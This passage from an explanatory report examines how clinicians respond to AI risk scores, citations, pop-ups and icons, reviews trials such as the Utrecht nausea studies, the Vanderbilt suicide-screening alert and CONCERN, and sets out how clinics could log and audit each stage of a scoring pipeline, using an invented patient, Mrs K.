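Asking doctors to judge the software's reliability case by case may not help either. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a small experiment in which ten physicians did this, and their judgments of reliability were right about 62% of the time. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for ten physicians in a control group, but the difference could be due to chance.

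### Citations and false reassurance

A citation seems safer than a general explanation because the reader can check the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians used citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

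The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the LLM's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The next table covers the decisions in which only one of the two, the physician or the LLM, was right at first.

| Situation | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: physician adopted the LLM's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
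| Physician right, LLM wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the citations was useful overall. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting passage, the LLM's answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they found none. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues think physicians had trouble telling a passage that proved the answer from one that was merely about the right disease or drug.

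The second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians rated the citations after seeing the LLM's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously, and their change of mind may have partly caused the favourable rating. Chanda and colleagues call the estimates imprecise and observational. The study had no group that saw the LLM's answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations made physicians more or less careful overall.

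The citations in the factual domain summaries described earlier support simpler claims, such as that Mrs K.'s daughter reported repeated questions. Mrs K.'s doctor can check that in seconds by reading the quoted note. If the same note were cited for "early Alzheimer's disease", it would resemble the misleading passages in the dermatology study, because it is relevant to the diagnosis but doesn't establish it.

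Citations in a summary should therefore support facts, never conclusions. The quoted words should appear next to the finding, since few doctors will open a link for every line. Contrary evidence needs a quotation too. If the summary gives a source for the daughter's remark but not for the nurse's note that Mrs K. named all her tablets, a doctor may take the remark more seriously only because it looks better documented.

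These inferences are reasonable but untested. The clinics could test them by putting a few errors into summaries of old records, such as an outdated diagnosis with an accurate quotation, and seeing whether doctors catch more of the errors with the quotations or without them.

### When separate scores agree

Domain scores that agree with each other can also reassure a doctor too much. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design outside medicine in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from software. Some saw only its overall assessment, while others also saw separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications.

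The researchers set up the task so that the overall assessment was right 75% of the time whether or not the two parts agreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the software more, but participants who could see that the parts agreed followed the software more. Seeing the parts disagree did not change their decisions.

In Mrs K.'s summary, memory and daily function both raise concern, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the late refill and the missed appointments may have nothing to do with her memory. The agreement adds even less if the evidence in both domains comes from one source, such as a worried relative. And if her doctor reads the scores as the car buyers did, the normal mood score may not make the doctor any more cautious.

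The participants were not clinicians, and in a real record, agreement between domains may also be a good reason for concern. Participants always saw an overall verdict alongside the parts, so the experiment is better evidence against showing domain scores next to an overall prediction than against showing them alone. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the software's reliability.

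### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

Some clinicians prefer to form their own impression before they see any advice, which seems likely to protect their independence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this order with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group used the LLM from the start. The other first wrote down its own diagnoses and next steps, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted them into the LLM for a second opinion and revised them.

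Physicians who used the LLM first scored 85% on a rubric covering their diagnoses, evidence and next steps, while those who used it second scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the LLM-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9% (p = 0.026). In the only study in Jackson and colleagues' review that tested order, clinicians also performed better when they saw the software's recommendation first. Showing the advice later may protect clinicians' independence, but these experiments suggest that it can reduce accuracy somewhat.

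In the second-opinion group, the LLM often seems to have copied the physician's answers, although the developers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the LLM's own list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, but only 3% of the time when the LLM went first and could not have seen the physician's answers. This disadvantage, rather than the order itself, may explain part of the difference between the groups.

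A conventional risk score has less of this problem, because nobody types the doctor's opinion into it. An LLM that reads the notes might still pick up a colleague's suspicion, as the first Epic sepsis score may have done through antibiotic orders. The clinics can reduce this risk by computing Mrs K.'s score before her doctor records a view, even if the doctor sees the score only afterwards.

When to show the score depends on the decision. For a slow, serious decision, such as diagnosing dementia, a doctor could reasonably write down an impression before seeing the score, and the clinics would gain a record of what the score changed. The delay is harder to justify when the decision is urgent or the model is clearly more accurate than the staff.

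### The cost in accuracy

The same trial supports one of the stronger arguments made by critics of score-only design, that insisting on a human decision could harm patients if software would make fewer mistakes deciding alone. Physicians with ordinary resources scored 75%. The LLM alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section, both numerically higher than the score of either group of physicians who used it.

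Other studies support the objection. Everett and colleagues report that in an earlier trial with the same cases, giving physicians an ordinary LLM did not significantly improve their scores, although the LLM alone had a median score of 92%. In the dermatology study, physicians with help were no more accurate than the LLM alone. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, most of them on other questions, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Several of these experiments used LLMs weaker than today's, so the gap may now be wider.

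The evidence is less one-sided than these averages suggest. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the LLM's lead over the physicians who used it first was not significant (p = 0.20), and the researchers scored only 30 of its responses. In the complex sepsis cases, physicians who saw a recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following it would have given 31.8%. The same software had looked better than clinicians across all past records. A hospital that removed the human decision because of that average would have given the worst treatment to the patients with the hardest cases.

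Vignettes also give the software an advantage, because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the important facts and written them down. An LLM that reasons very well about a complete case history may do much worse when it has only Mrs K.'s late refill and one remark from her daughter, whereas her doctor can also ask her questions.

The final decision also depends on more than accuracy. A model may well estimate Mrs K.'s risk better than her doctor can, and if so, the doctor shouldn't change 22% to 10% on a hunch. But whether 22% justifies a lumbar puncture depends on how Mrs K. weighs having the procedure against knowing the result, which a rubric of correct diagnoses doesn't cover. The objection is strongest for frequent, well-defined predictions whose outcomes the hospital can check, and weakest where patients with the same risk could reasonably want different things.

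A score-only system should limit which part of the judgement the clinician takes over. She can correct wrong facts in the software's data, add missing ones, and decide what the risk means for the patient. She may also be right to disagree with the estimate for other reasons, but clinics should record those disagreements and check how often changing the estimate improved it.

### What vignettes can show

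Vignettes are good for isolating the effect of a display. Researchers can show hundreds of clinicians the same patient and the same wrong advice, randomize only the wording, and attribute any difference in responses to the wording. They can also include as many errors as they need without endangering anyone. In ordinary care, a serious error may be too rare to study, and the hospital may not recognize it until months later.

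Vignettes are much worse at predicting how large an effect will be on a ward. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings and only one followed clinicians' behaviour over time. Twelve used simulated software, with the researchers controlling its advice. Clinicians who work with a real system for months can learn where it fails, or stop paying attention to it.

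Time pressure may also change the results. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians spent more than ten minutes on an average case. In an experiment described by Jackson and colleagues, time limits made unaided clinicians less accurate, and those with AI relied on it to make up the loss. This reliance helps when the software is right, but it suggests that rushed doctors are less likely to catch its errors. Participants also knew that researchers were watching. One physician in the sepsis experiment spent longer on the patient because they felt as though someone was judging the decision, and that feeling might fade after many alerts.

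The biggest limitation of these experiments for screening is that participants read a vignette about every patient assigned to them, whatever the software's output was. In the invented clinics, the output determines whether anyone reads Mrs K.'s record at all. A flag that hardly changes the judgement of a doctor already studying her case could still have a large effect by bringing her to the doctor's attention, and a missing flag could leave her unseen. An experiment that measured only what doctors do after opening the record would miss both effects.

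Hospitals can still use vignettes to reject a bad display before it reaches patients. Mrs K.'s clinics could take old cases with known outcomes, include some in which the score was badly wrong, and randomly show their own doctors the probability, the flag or a recommendation. They would need to count both the wrong outputs doctors accepted and the right ones they ignored, because a display that did well on only one measure might just be persuasive or easy to ignore. If the probability and the recommendation did equally well, the clinics would need a trial in real care to choose between them.

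## Risk scores in clinical practice: trials and their results

Anaesthetists at the University Medical Center Utrecht used the same risk score in two studies, first without a recommendation and then with one. Together, these studies are the closest thing to a direct comparison of assistive and directive output in real care. The score, discussed earlier for its missing predictors, estimates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, which patients find very unpleasant and drugs can often prevent.

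### Nausea after surgery in Utrecht

In the first study, from March 2006 to December 2007, Kappen and colleagues randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 adults having planned operations. One group saw each patient's predicted risk on the screen during the operation, and the other worked as usual. The team randomised doctors instead of patients because a doctor who sees the score for some patients may get better at guessing it for the rest.

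The anaesthetists who saw the score also attended teaching sessions on the model and the drugs. After a year they received an email comparing their patients' nausea with the hospital average. But nobody told them how many drugs to give at a given level of risk.

Among patients whose anaesthetists had the score, 41% had nausea or vomiting within 24 hours, compared with 43% under usual care (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.87–1.10). Anaesthetists with the score gave preventive treatment at an estimated twice the usual rate (rate ratio 2.0, 1.6–2.4). That estimate comes from a statistical model in which the effect of the display varies with the patient's risk, and the increase in the raw numbers is much smaller. The table shows four of the ten risk groups, with averages calculated from the published percentages. "Treatments" are three anti-nausea drugs and the choice of an intravenous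 anaesthetic over an inhaled one.

| Predicted risk | Treatments per patient, usual care | Treatments per patient, score shown | Nausea, usual care | Nausea, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 37–42% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 45% | 43% |
| 52–59% | 0.91 | 1.21 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

The researchers had planned for a fall in nausea from 30% to 20%. They assumed that each drug would cut the risk by a quarter and that high-risk patients would get more than one extra drug. Patients actually got an average of about 0.09 extra treatments, which on the same assumption would reduce nausea by only about one percentage point. The overall result therefore doesn't show that the score was useless, because anaesthetists may have changed their prescribing too little.

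The result for the highest-risk patients is harder to explain. They received about half a treatment more on average, which should have reduced their rate of nausea from 69% to about 60%, but the rate was 68%. The drugs may have worked less well than in earlier trials, which often recruited narrow groups of patients, or the model may not have identified the patients the drugs could help. Kappen and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They also had to impute missing outcomes for the 30% of patients without complete follow-up.

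In the second study, *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) showed anaesthetists the risk together with a recommended treatment, and compared patients treated before and after the change (1,483 in all). After the change, patients at higher risk received an average of 0.5 more drugs each (0.4–0.6). Nausea became less common (odds ratio 0.60, 0.43–0.83), especially among high-risk patients (0.45, 0.28–0.72). An odds ratio of 0.60 would lower a 50% risk to about 38%.

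The highest-risk patients in the first study had also received about half an extra drug on average, and their nausea hardly changed. If each drug cuts the risk by a quarter, half a drug would lower a 50% risk only to about 43%. The second study's confidence interval includes an effect that small, but something besides the recommendation may also have helped.

Because the second study was not randomised, any other change in care between the two periods could have affected the results. Of its 42 attending physicians, 34 had also been in the first trial and had received its results, which may have persuaded them to prescribe more regardless of what the screen recommended. However, both prescribing and nausea changed in step with the patient's risk, as one would expect if the recommendation was the cause.

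In interviews and a survey, anaesthetists from the first study explained why a bare probability was hard to use. They usually decided about nausea by intuition, so working with a percentage took effort, and during an operation they had more pressing concerns. They also had to consider the side effects of anti-nausea drugs, which include irregular heart rhythms and high blood sugar, and facts outside the model, such as whether the patient would need opioids. Kappen and colleagues think probabilities alone may work better where clinicians already reason with them.

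A recommendation saves the anaesthetist this effort, but it has a threshold built in. The 2015 paper concludes that a hospital that wants to eliminate almost all nausea must set lower thresholds and accept more drug use. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on side effects, which the first trial did not actively monitor.

### A pop-up or an icon for suicide risk

Clinicians can also fail to act on a score because they don't notice it. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared two ways of displaying the same warning at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They chose neurology clinics because some neurological diseases, such as Huntington's, raise the risk of suicide, but the clinics didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide.

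When a patient checked in, the software calculated the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly selected one of two displays for the clinician. One was a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician's work. The other showed the words "Elevated Suicide Risk Score" in a side panel, and hovering over them opened the same window. In both groups, the clinician decided whether to assess the patient. Between August 2022 and February 2023, 596 of 7,732 visits met the threshold, involving 561 patients.

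| | Pop-up | Side panel only | Similar patients a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The pop-up made clinicians much more likely to decide to screen (odds ratio 17.7, 6.4–48.8). The 8% from a year earlier is based on assessments recorded in the notes, so it should be compared with 22% for the pop-up and 4% for the side panel. On that measure, the pop-up nearly tripled the rate, and the side panel seems not to have increased it.

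In almost half of the visits where clinicians chose to screen after a pop-up, the notes contain no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may have clicked the option just to close the window. Counting clicks instead of documented assessments would have made the pop-up seem about twice as effective.

Unlike the Utrecht studies, this trial largely separates the effect of getting a clinician's attention from the effect of recommending an action. Both groups had the same warning and options, and the main difference was whether clinicians had to look for them. The separation isn't perfect, because clinicians who never hovered over the side panel didn't see the options. Still, a team whose score goes unused should check whether clinicians have noticed it before adding a recommendation.

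The researchers designed the trial to measure decisions to screen, and it was too small to show whether screening prevents suicide attempts. The records contained no suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group over the following 30 days. If every patient had a true risk of at least 2%, we would expect about 11 of the 561 to attempt suicide. Some attempts may be missing from the records, but the gap suggests that the scores were too high for these clinics.

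### Colour-coded risk in the CONCERN trial

The strongest evidence that a score can help patients without recommending an action comes from CONCERN, an early-warning system based on nurses' notes. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, nurses who are worried about a patient check more often and write more comments, but colleagues rarely read these comments. CONCERN uses such patterns to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, and shows the result as a green, yellow or red icon that updates every hour.

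Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 units in four American hospitals. In half of the units, the icon appeared on the patient list, the first screen after logging in. Every nurse, doctor and other prescriber on the team could see it and double-click it for details. The hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. The researchers published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, but the figures below are mainly from the 2024 preprint.

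Patients in units with the icon had a 36% lower risk of dying in hospital (hazard ratio 0.64, 0.53–0.78) and a slightly lower risk of sepsis (0.93, 0.86–0.99). Their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher (1.25, 1.09–1.43). Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. Stays averaged 158 hours with the icon and 173 without it, a reduction of about 9%, although the preprint's summary gives 11.2%.

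NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. These rates are unadjusted, and the usual-care group included 12 intensive care units, while the icon group included nine. The 36% reduction is adjusted for time in intensive care. It would still be an impressive result for a coloured icon, with about one death avoided for every 300 patients at a baseline death rate of 0.95%.

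The way the researchers counted deaths also makes the result less certain. The analysis counted only each patient's first serious event, so if a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and later died there, it included the transfer but not the death. An icon that led to more transfers could therefore reduce the recorded deaths without saving anyone.

That probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The units with the icon would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths at the usual-care rates. They actually had 505 transfers and 181 deaths. Even if all of the 58 or so extra transfers had ended in death, about 75 of the 133 fewer deaths would still be unexplained. This arithmetic ignores the differences between the groups, so it is only a rough check. A comparison of all deaths in hospital, whatever happened first, would be more convincing.

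Unplanned transfers to intensive care increased, although the trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists them among the bad outcomes that the system was meant to reduce. Rossetti and colleagues now interpret the increase as a sign that patients reached intensive care in time to benefit. That is plausible, given the fall in deaths, but the icon also made extra work for intensive care. In a commentary for the website JournalFeed, Liu advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

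CONCERN's icon was as passive as Vanderbilt's side panel, so a display can be useful without interrupting people. But the settings were very different. Watching for deterioration is a central part of hospital care, and staff already knew how to call a doctor or a rapid response team, whereas asking about suicide was not routine in the neurology clinics. CONCERN's icon also appeared on a list that the whole team used, where a colleague could notice a red mark that one doctor had missed.

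A score's effect may also depend on the information it contains. A score for nausea combines facts that an anaesthetist mostly knows already, such as the patient's age and sex, whereas CONCERN gave doctors information they often lacked, namely the nurses' unspoken worry. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti attributes the benefits to making nurses' instincts visible to the whole team. The trial did not test this explanation separately, but it is still worth asking whether any score gives clinicians information they don't already have.

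### Other trials of early warnings and mortality scores

A trial at the University of Virginia tested a similar idea with less success. Its system, CoMET, used heart and breathing monitors to estimate the risk of imminent deterioration, and displayed how that risk had changed over time. Staff had training, and the team heard the scores on daily rounds. Researchers randomised groups of beds to have the display or not, and measured how many hours patients went without an emergency. The display did not significantly increase that number.

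In the CoMET trial, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and sicker patients tended to move into them. The analysis excluded patients once they moved, so the groups were no longer fully random. The moves suggest that staff valued the display, but they also make it hard to know whether it helped. Patients also moved between units in CONCERN, and its researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

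2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* summarises another negative result. In the randomised REVEAL-HF trial, giving clinicians an estimate of the patient's risk of dying within a year did not influence their decisions. A doctor can respond to a likely emergency tonight by checking on the patient, but a 30% risk of death within a year could be a reason to adjust medicines, discuss the patient's wishes or do nothing new. The summary criticises the trial for reducing clinical decisions to responses to an EHR alert. The trial could therefore have missed effects such as a franker conversation with the family.

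Two non-randomised studies tested warnings that went directly to the people expected to respond.

| System | What staff received | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHARTWatch, St Michael's Hospital, Toronto | Immediate alerts, emails to nurses twice a day and to the palliative care team once a day | The 43 months before its introduction | Non-palliative deaths of 1.6%, compared with 2.1% before |
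| Alerts at Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | Immediate alerts to the patient's care team | Patients whose alerts the software generated but did not send | Patients 43% more likely to receive escalated care, and less likely to die |

The CHARTWatch figures are from HospiMedica's *AI-Based System Reduces Risk of Unexpected Deaths in Hospitalized Patients*. The comparison covers more than five years, long enough for staffing, treatments and the mix of patients to change. HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* describes the Mount Sinai study, which included 2,740 patients in four units. The Mount Sinai comparison is stronger because the software assessed both groups, but the units or patients may still have differed in ways that affected survival.

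In both hospitals, the benefit may have come from the whole arrangement rather than the prediction. Two emails a day give nurses a regular time to discuss their sickest patients, which might help even if the model were only moderately accurate. A hospital that used the same model without the emails couldn't expect the same result.

Earlier warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests have had mixed results, according to NEJM Journal Watch. CONCERN therefore shows what one well-designed system achieved in four hospitals, and is weak evidence for a different score in a different setting. Its trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals were short of staff and patients were often very ill. An extra warning might help more under those conditions than in a calm, fully staffed ward, or less if nobody had time to respond.

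### The cost of alerts and checking

Someone has to read each risk score and often check it, which Modi (2026) calls "verification work" in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*. A doctor who already knows that a patient is deteriorating may still have to open the alert, look at the data behind it and record whether she agrees. According to Modi, hospital staff can face dozens of alerts in a shift, many of which require a written response. Several products in the same EHR may also warn about the same patient or give conflicting advice.

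Better predictions don't necessarily solve this problem. Modi cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. This doesn't prove that the alerts caused the exhaustion, since busy wards with very sick patients also produce more alerts. But a model that recalculates every patient's risk many times a day could create more work than a simple rule, even if each alert is more likely to be right.

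The model in the Vanderbilt trial gave clinicians little extra work. Screening everyone would have meant about 60 patients a day across the clinics, and the model reduced this to between four and six. About 70 clinicians received 289 pop-ups over six months, or roughly four each, so the trial shows how clinicians respond to a rare interruption. If the pop-up appeared several times a day, many more of them might dismiss it without reading it, as hospitals have found with sepsis alerts.

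The invented clinics can estimate the work before they choose a cut-off. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to check the record behind each flag:

| Cut-off | Patients with flags | Time spent checking | Checking time per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,825 | 152 hours | 23 minutes |
| 0.30 | 630 | 53 hours | 13 minutes |

Spending twenty-three minutes to find one patient with undetected impairment may well be worthwhile, but the clinics still have to find the 152 hours. The treatment threshold formula can include this time as part of the harm of a false alarm. If the clinics leave it out, the lower cut-off will look better than it is, and the doctors will check less carefully to save time.

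Paperwork can also increase the pressure to follow a score. Some hospitals monitor how often clinicians depart from the software's advice, and Modi reports that in some organisations clinicians feel they must explain more when they reject the advice than when they follow it. Agreeing is then quicker and safer. If Mrs K.'s doctor had to write a paragraph to leave a "high risk" patient untested but could order a test with one click, the clinics would in effect be recommending the test. They could avoid this by asking for an equally short reason for either choice.

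An icon such as CONCERN's interrupts nobody, but staff still have to notice a change of colour, find out what caused it and decide whether to act, and transfers use scarce beds. A hospital that counted only pop-ups would record no burden from this system. Modi recommends that hospitals measure mental workload, fatigue and patients' experience alongside accuracy, and remove an existing task when they add a new one.

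### Decisions before launch

The first decision is who receives the score. CONCERN showed it to the whole team, while CHARTWatch emailed particular groups. In another American programme, remote nurses reviewed the records of high-risk patients and passed their findings to the hospital's rapid response team, so bedside staff had less checking to do. When more people receive a score, someone is more likely to notice it, but each person may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. For Mrs K., the clinics could send the score to her own doctor and name a nurse to follow up any score that nobody has opened within two weeks.

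Clinicians should see the score while they can still act on it. In Utrecht it appeared only once the anaesthetic record was open, which left time to give anti-nausea drugs but probably little time to reconsider the type of anaesthetic. At Vanderbilt the software calculated the risk at check-in, and neurologists had asked the designers for a way to return to the warning later in the visit. A pop-up about Mrs K.'s memory would be useless while her doctor is treating her for chest pain. The day before a routine appointment would be better, because the doctor would have time to read the record and perhaps ask Mrs K. to bring her daughter.

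The team also has to agree on what clinicians may do in response to a score. Vanderbilt's designers gave clinicians a form for recording suicide assessments, because the neurologists had asked for an easier way to document them. Mrs K.'s doctor could offer a memory test, correct a fact in the record, arrange to ask again in six months, or record that Mrs K. had declined. The options should also include "No action needed". Otherwise, doctors who reach that conclusion will have to ignore the score, and nobody will be able to tell them apart from doctors who never saw it.

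The Utrecht results are a reason to consider adding a recommendation to the score when the next step is cheap and harmless, such as a memory test, while leaving the diagnosis open. The clinics would have to test this, because a non-randomised study of nausea is weak evidence for dementia care. They could randomise practices to show either the score alone or the score with "offer a memory test", and measure completed tests, new diagnoses and patients' distress as well as clicks.

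Kappen and colleagues recommend that a team planning such a trial first estimate how much the score could change decisions, how much those changes could help patients, and whether the effect would be large enough to detect. They also recommend observing what clinicians already do. In Utrecht, anaesthetists without the score already gave about four times as many preventive treatments to the highest-risk patients as to the lowest-risk ones, so the score could add less to their decisions.

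A silent trial, in which the software calculates scores but shows them to nobody, can reveal technical faults and poor calibration. Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI, silently tested a model for predicting deterioration throughout 2024 before it went live in May 2025. For the invented clinics, a silent trial of a few weeks would also show how many patients exceed the cut-off. If there are more than the clinics can see, then before showing doctors any scores they need to hire staff, raise the cut-off or decide to spread the invitations over several years.

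## Checking who really decides: records and audits

Once the invented clinics start showing scores to their doctors, they need to find out whether the doctors are judging each case or just following the flags. They can't learn this from the software's design, so they need a record of what happened to each patient at each stage, including the patients no doctor looked at.

### Stages an auditor can check

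An auditor can check a staged pipeline only if the software saves the output of each stage and the next stage works from that saved output alone. Suppose an LLM extracts facts from a patient's notes and a logistic regression turns them into a score. An auditor can correct one fact, rerun the regression and see how much the score changes. The auditor can't do this if a single LLM reads the whole record and writes the summary and the score together. The summary may then be accurate even though the score depends on a remark that the summary leaves out.

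Running the same LLM again may not reproduce what the doctor saw. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) examined an LLM that answers questions about sepsis care from patients' records at a San Diego health system. When the LLM answered the same question about the same patient more than once, pairs of answers matched 95.4% of the time on average, and 86.4% of the time for questions about whether the patient had an infection. The clinics therefore have to save the summary that Mrs K.'s doctor read.

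### What to record for each patient

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for records that software creates each time a person or program uses a medical AI model. Its nine fields cover the time and identifying details, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate work, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. A shared number links the records from different stages of one run. The software opens each record when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes.

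For Mrs K., a complete entry might look like this:

| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | "Daughter says she repeats questions" (doctor's note, 12 March), and every other fact used |
| Model and prompt versions | Extraction model 3.1, prompt 14, risk model 2.0 |
| Raw and calibrated score | 0.41 raw, 22% calibrated |
| Summary as displayed | Saved copy of the screen |
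| Thresholds applied | 10% for offering a memory test, in force since 1 September |
| Who saw it, and when | Her doctor opened the summary at 9:12 and the score at 9:15 |
| Judgement before the score | "Probably normal ageing, would not test" |
| Judgement after the score | "Offer a memory test" |
| Action and reason | Test booked: "Score made me reread the March note" |

MedLog has no separate field for the judgement a clinician makes before seeing the output, so the clinics would have to add one. The dates when each threshold was in use matter because hospitals change their thresholds. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a protocol for a study of a fall-prevention tool, groups patients by arrival date for this reason.

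An auditor also needs to know whether the score came before or after the doctor first suspected the condition. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Epic's sepsis model looks accurate when researchers include predictions it made after patients had already received tests or treatment for sepsis.

The log should also include patients the software does not flag. In a Vietnamese hospital where Noori and colleagues tested MedLog, the software created a record only when the predicted probability of severe tetanus passed 50%, so an auditor could study false alarms but not missed patients. In Bern, the software logged every prediction for patients in intensive care, one every five minutes.

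Dinc and Ardic (2026) argue in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that an audit trail should also include the options the software rejected and doctors' reasons for departing from its advice. Clinics should ask for an equally short reason when doctors follow the advice, so that agreeing isn't easier than disagreeing.

### Tracing a missed diagnosis

Suppose the software had given Mrs K. a score of 7%, so she never got a flag, and a hospital diagnosed her with dementia a year later. Her case alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong, so the auditor has to check each stage:

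| Stage | What the auditor compares | Evidence of an error at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Saved facts and original notes | A fact is missing, wrong or about someone else |
| Summary | Displayed text and saved facts | The text omits or distorts a correct fact |
| Score | Scores and outcomes of similar patients | Far more than 7% of patients with this score have impairment |
| Threshold | Cut-off in use and cut-off approved | They differ, or the approved one excludes patients the clinics meant to test |
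| Judgement | What the doctor saw, did and wrote | She had the right information but gave no good reason for her decision |

The auditor finds that the LLM misread "Daughter says she repeats questions" and recorded the problem as the daughter's, which left the summary with no information about Mrs K.'s memory. When the auditor corrects the fact and reruns the later stages, the score rises to 22%, above the 10% cut-off, so Mrs K. would have been invited without the extraction error. With a cut-off of 30%, she would not have been invited even with the fact corrected, and the auditor would have to question the threshold as well. Her doctor made no error of judgement, because nobody had shown her the case.

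Some errors become visible only across many patients. The Bern system, BEACON, predicts failure of the circulation or breathing. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk was 0.18 if blood lactate had been tested in the past two hours, but 0.01 if the last test was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor at the bedside would have seen only a falling score and might well have found it reassuring. An earlier study had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded periods when lactate measurements were missing.

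### A jump at the threshold

The clearest sign that a flag is making the decision is a sudden change in what doctors do at the cut-off. Suppose the clinics flag patients above 0.30 for possible referral to a memory clinic, and doctors are supposed to decide each case for themselves:

| Calibrated score | Patients | Referred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26–0.28 | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| 0.28–0.30 | 50 | 6 (12%) |
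| 0.30–0.32 | 50 | 44 (88%) |
| 0.32–0.34 | 50 | 45 (90%) |

The average risk of impairment is about 29% just below the cut-off and 31% just above it. That difference amounts to one more person with impairment per 50 patients, but doctors referred 38 more per 50 above the cut-off. If the two groups are otherwise alike and a flag never stops a doctor from referring, doctors would refer 12% of these patients with or without a flag, would not refer another 12% in either case, and would refer the remaining 76% only if they were flagged.

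Researchers call this method regression discontinuity. Lewicki, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests*, applied it to 38,042 blood tests for prostate cancer at the University of Michigan. The laboratory marked a result "abnormal" if it was above a limit for the patient's age, such as 3.5 for men in their fifties. Estimated cancer risk rose smoothly across the limit, but the odds of referral to a urologist were ten times higher for marked results (odds ratio 10.03, 95% confidence interval 7.53–13.47). The university did not require referral, and doctors still used some discretion, since only 52% of marked results led to one within six months.

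A smaller jump in prescribing appeared when British guidelines recommended statins for patients with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 20%. In *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance*, Scott, Redaniel and colleagues (2022) found that GPs prescribed statins within 60 days to 9.7% of patients with a score of 19 and 18.1% of those with a score of 20. The threshold clearly influenced GPs, but most patients on both sides of it got no prescription in that time.

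Before auditors attribute a jump in decisions at the cut-off to the flag, they should check that other patient characteristics, such as age, don't also jump there. They should also check that the number of patients just above the cut-off isn't suspiciously high or low, because a doctor who wants a referral might edit the record until the score passes. Scott and colleagues tested for this kind of manipulation and found no sign of it.

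If the clinics have agreed to invite everyone above 10% for a memory test, a jump in invitations at 10% means that staff are following the policy. A jump in referrals is a problem, because the clinics have told patients that a doctor decides each one. Referrals might also jump because doctors rarely open the records of patients without flags. The auditor can compare referrals among opened records only, but this check is rough because doctors probably open the more worrying ones.

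The method cannot detect doctors who simply follow the percentage, because their referrals rise gradually with the score and show no jump.

### Why high agreement proves little

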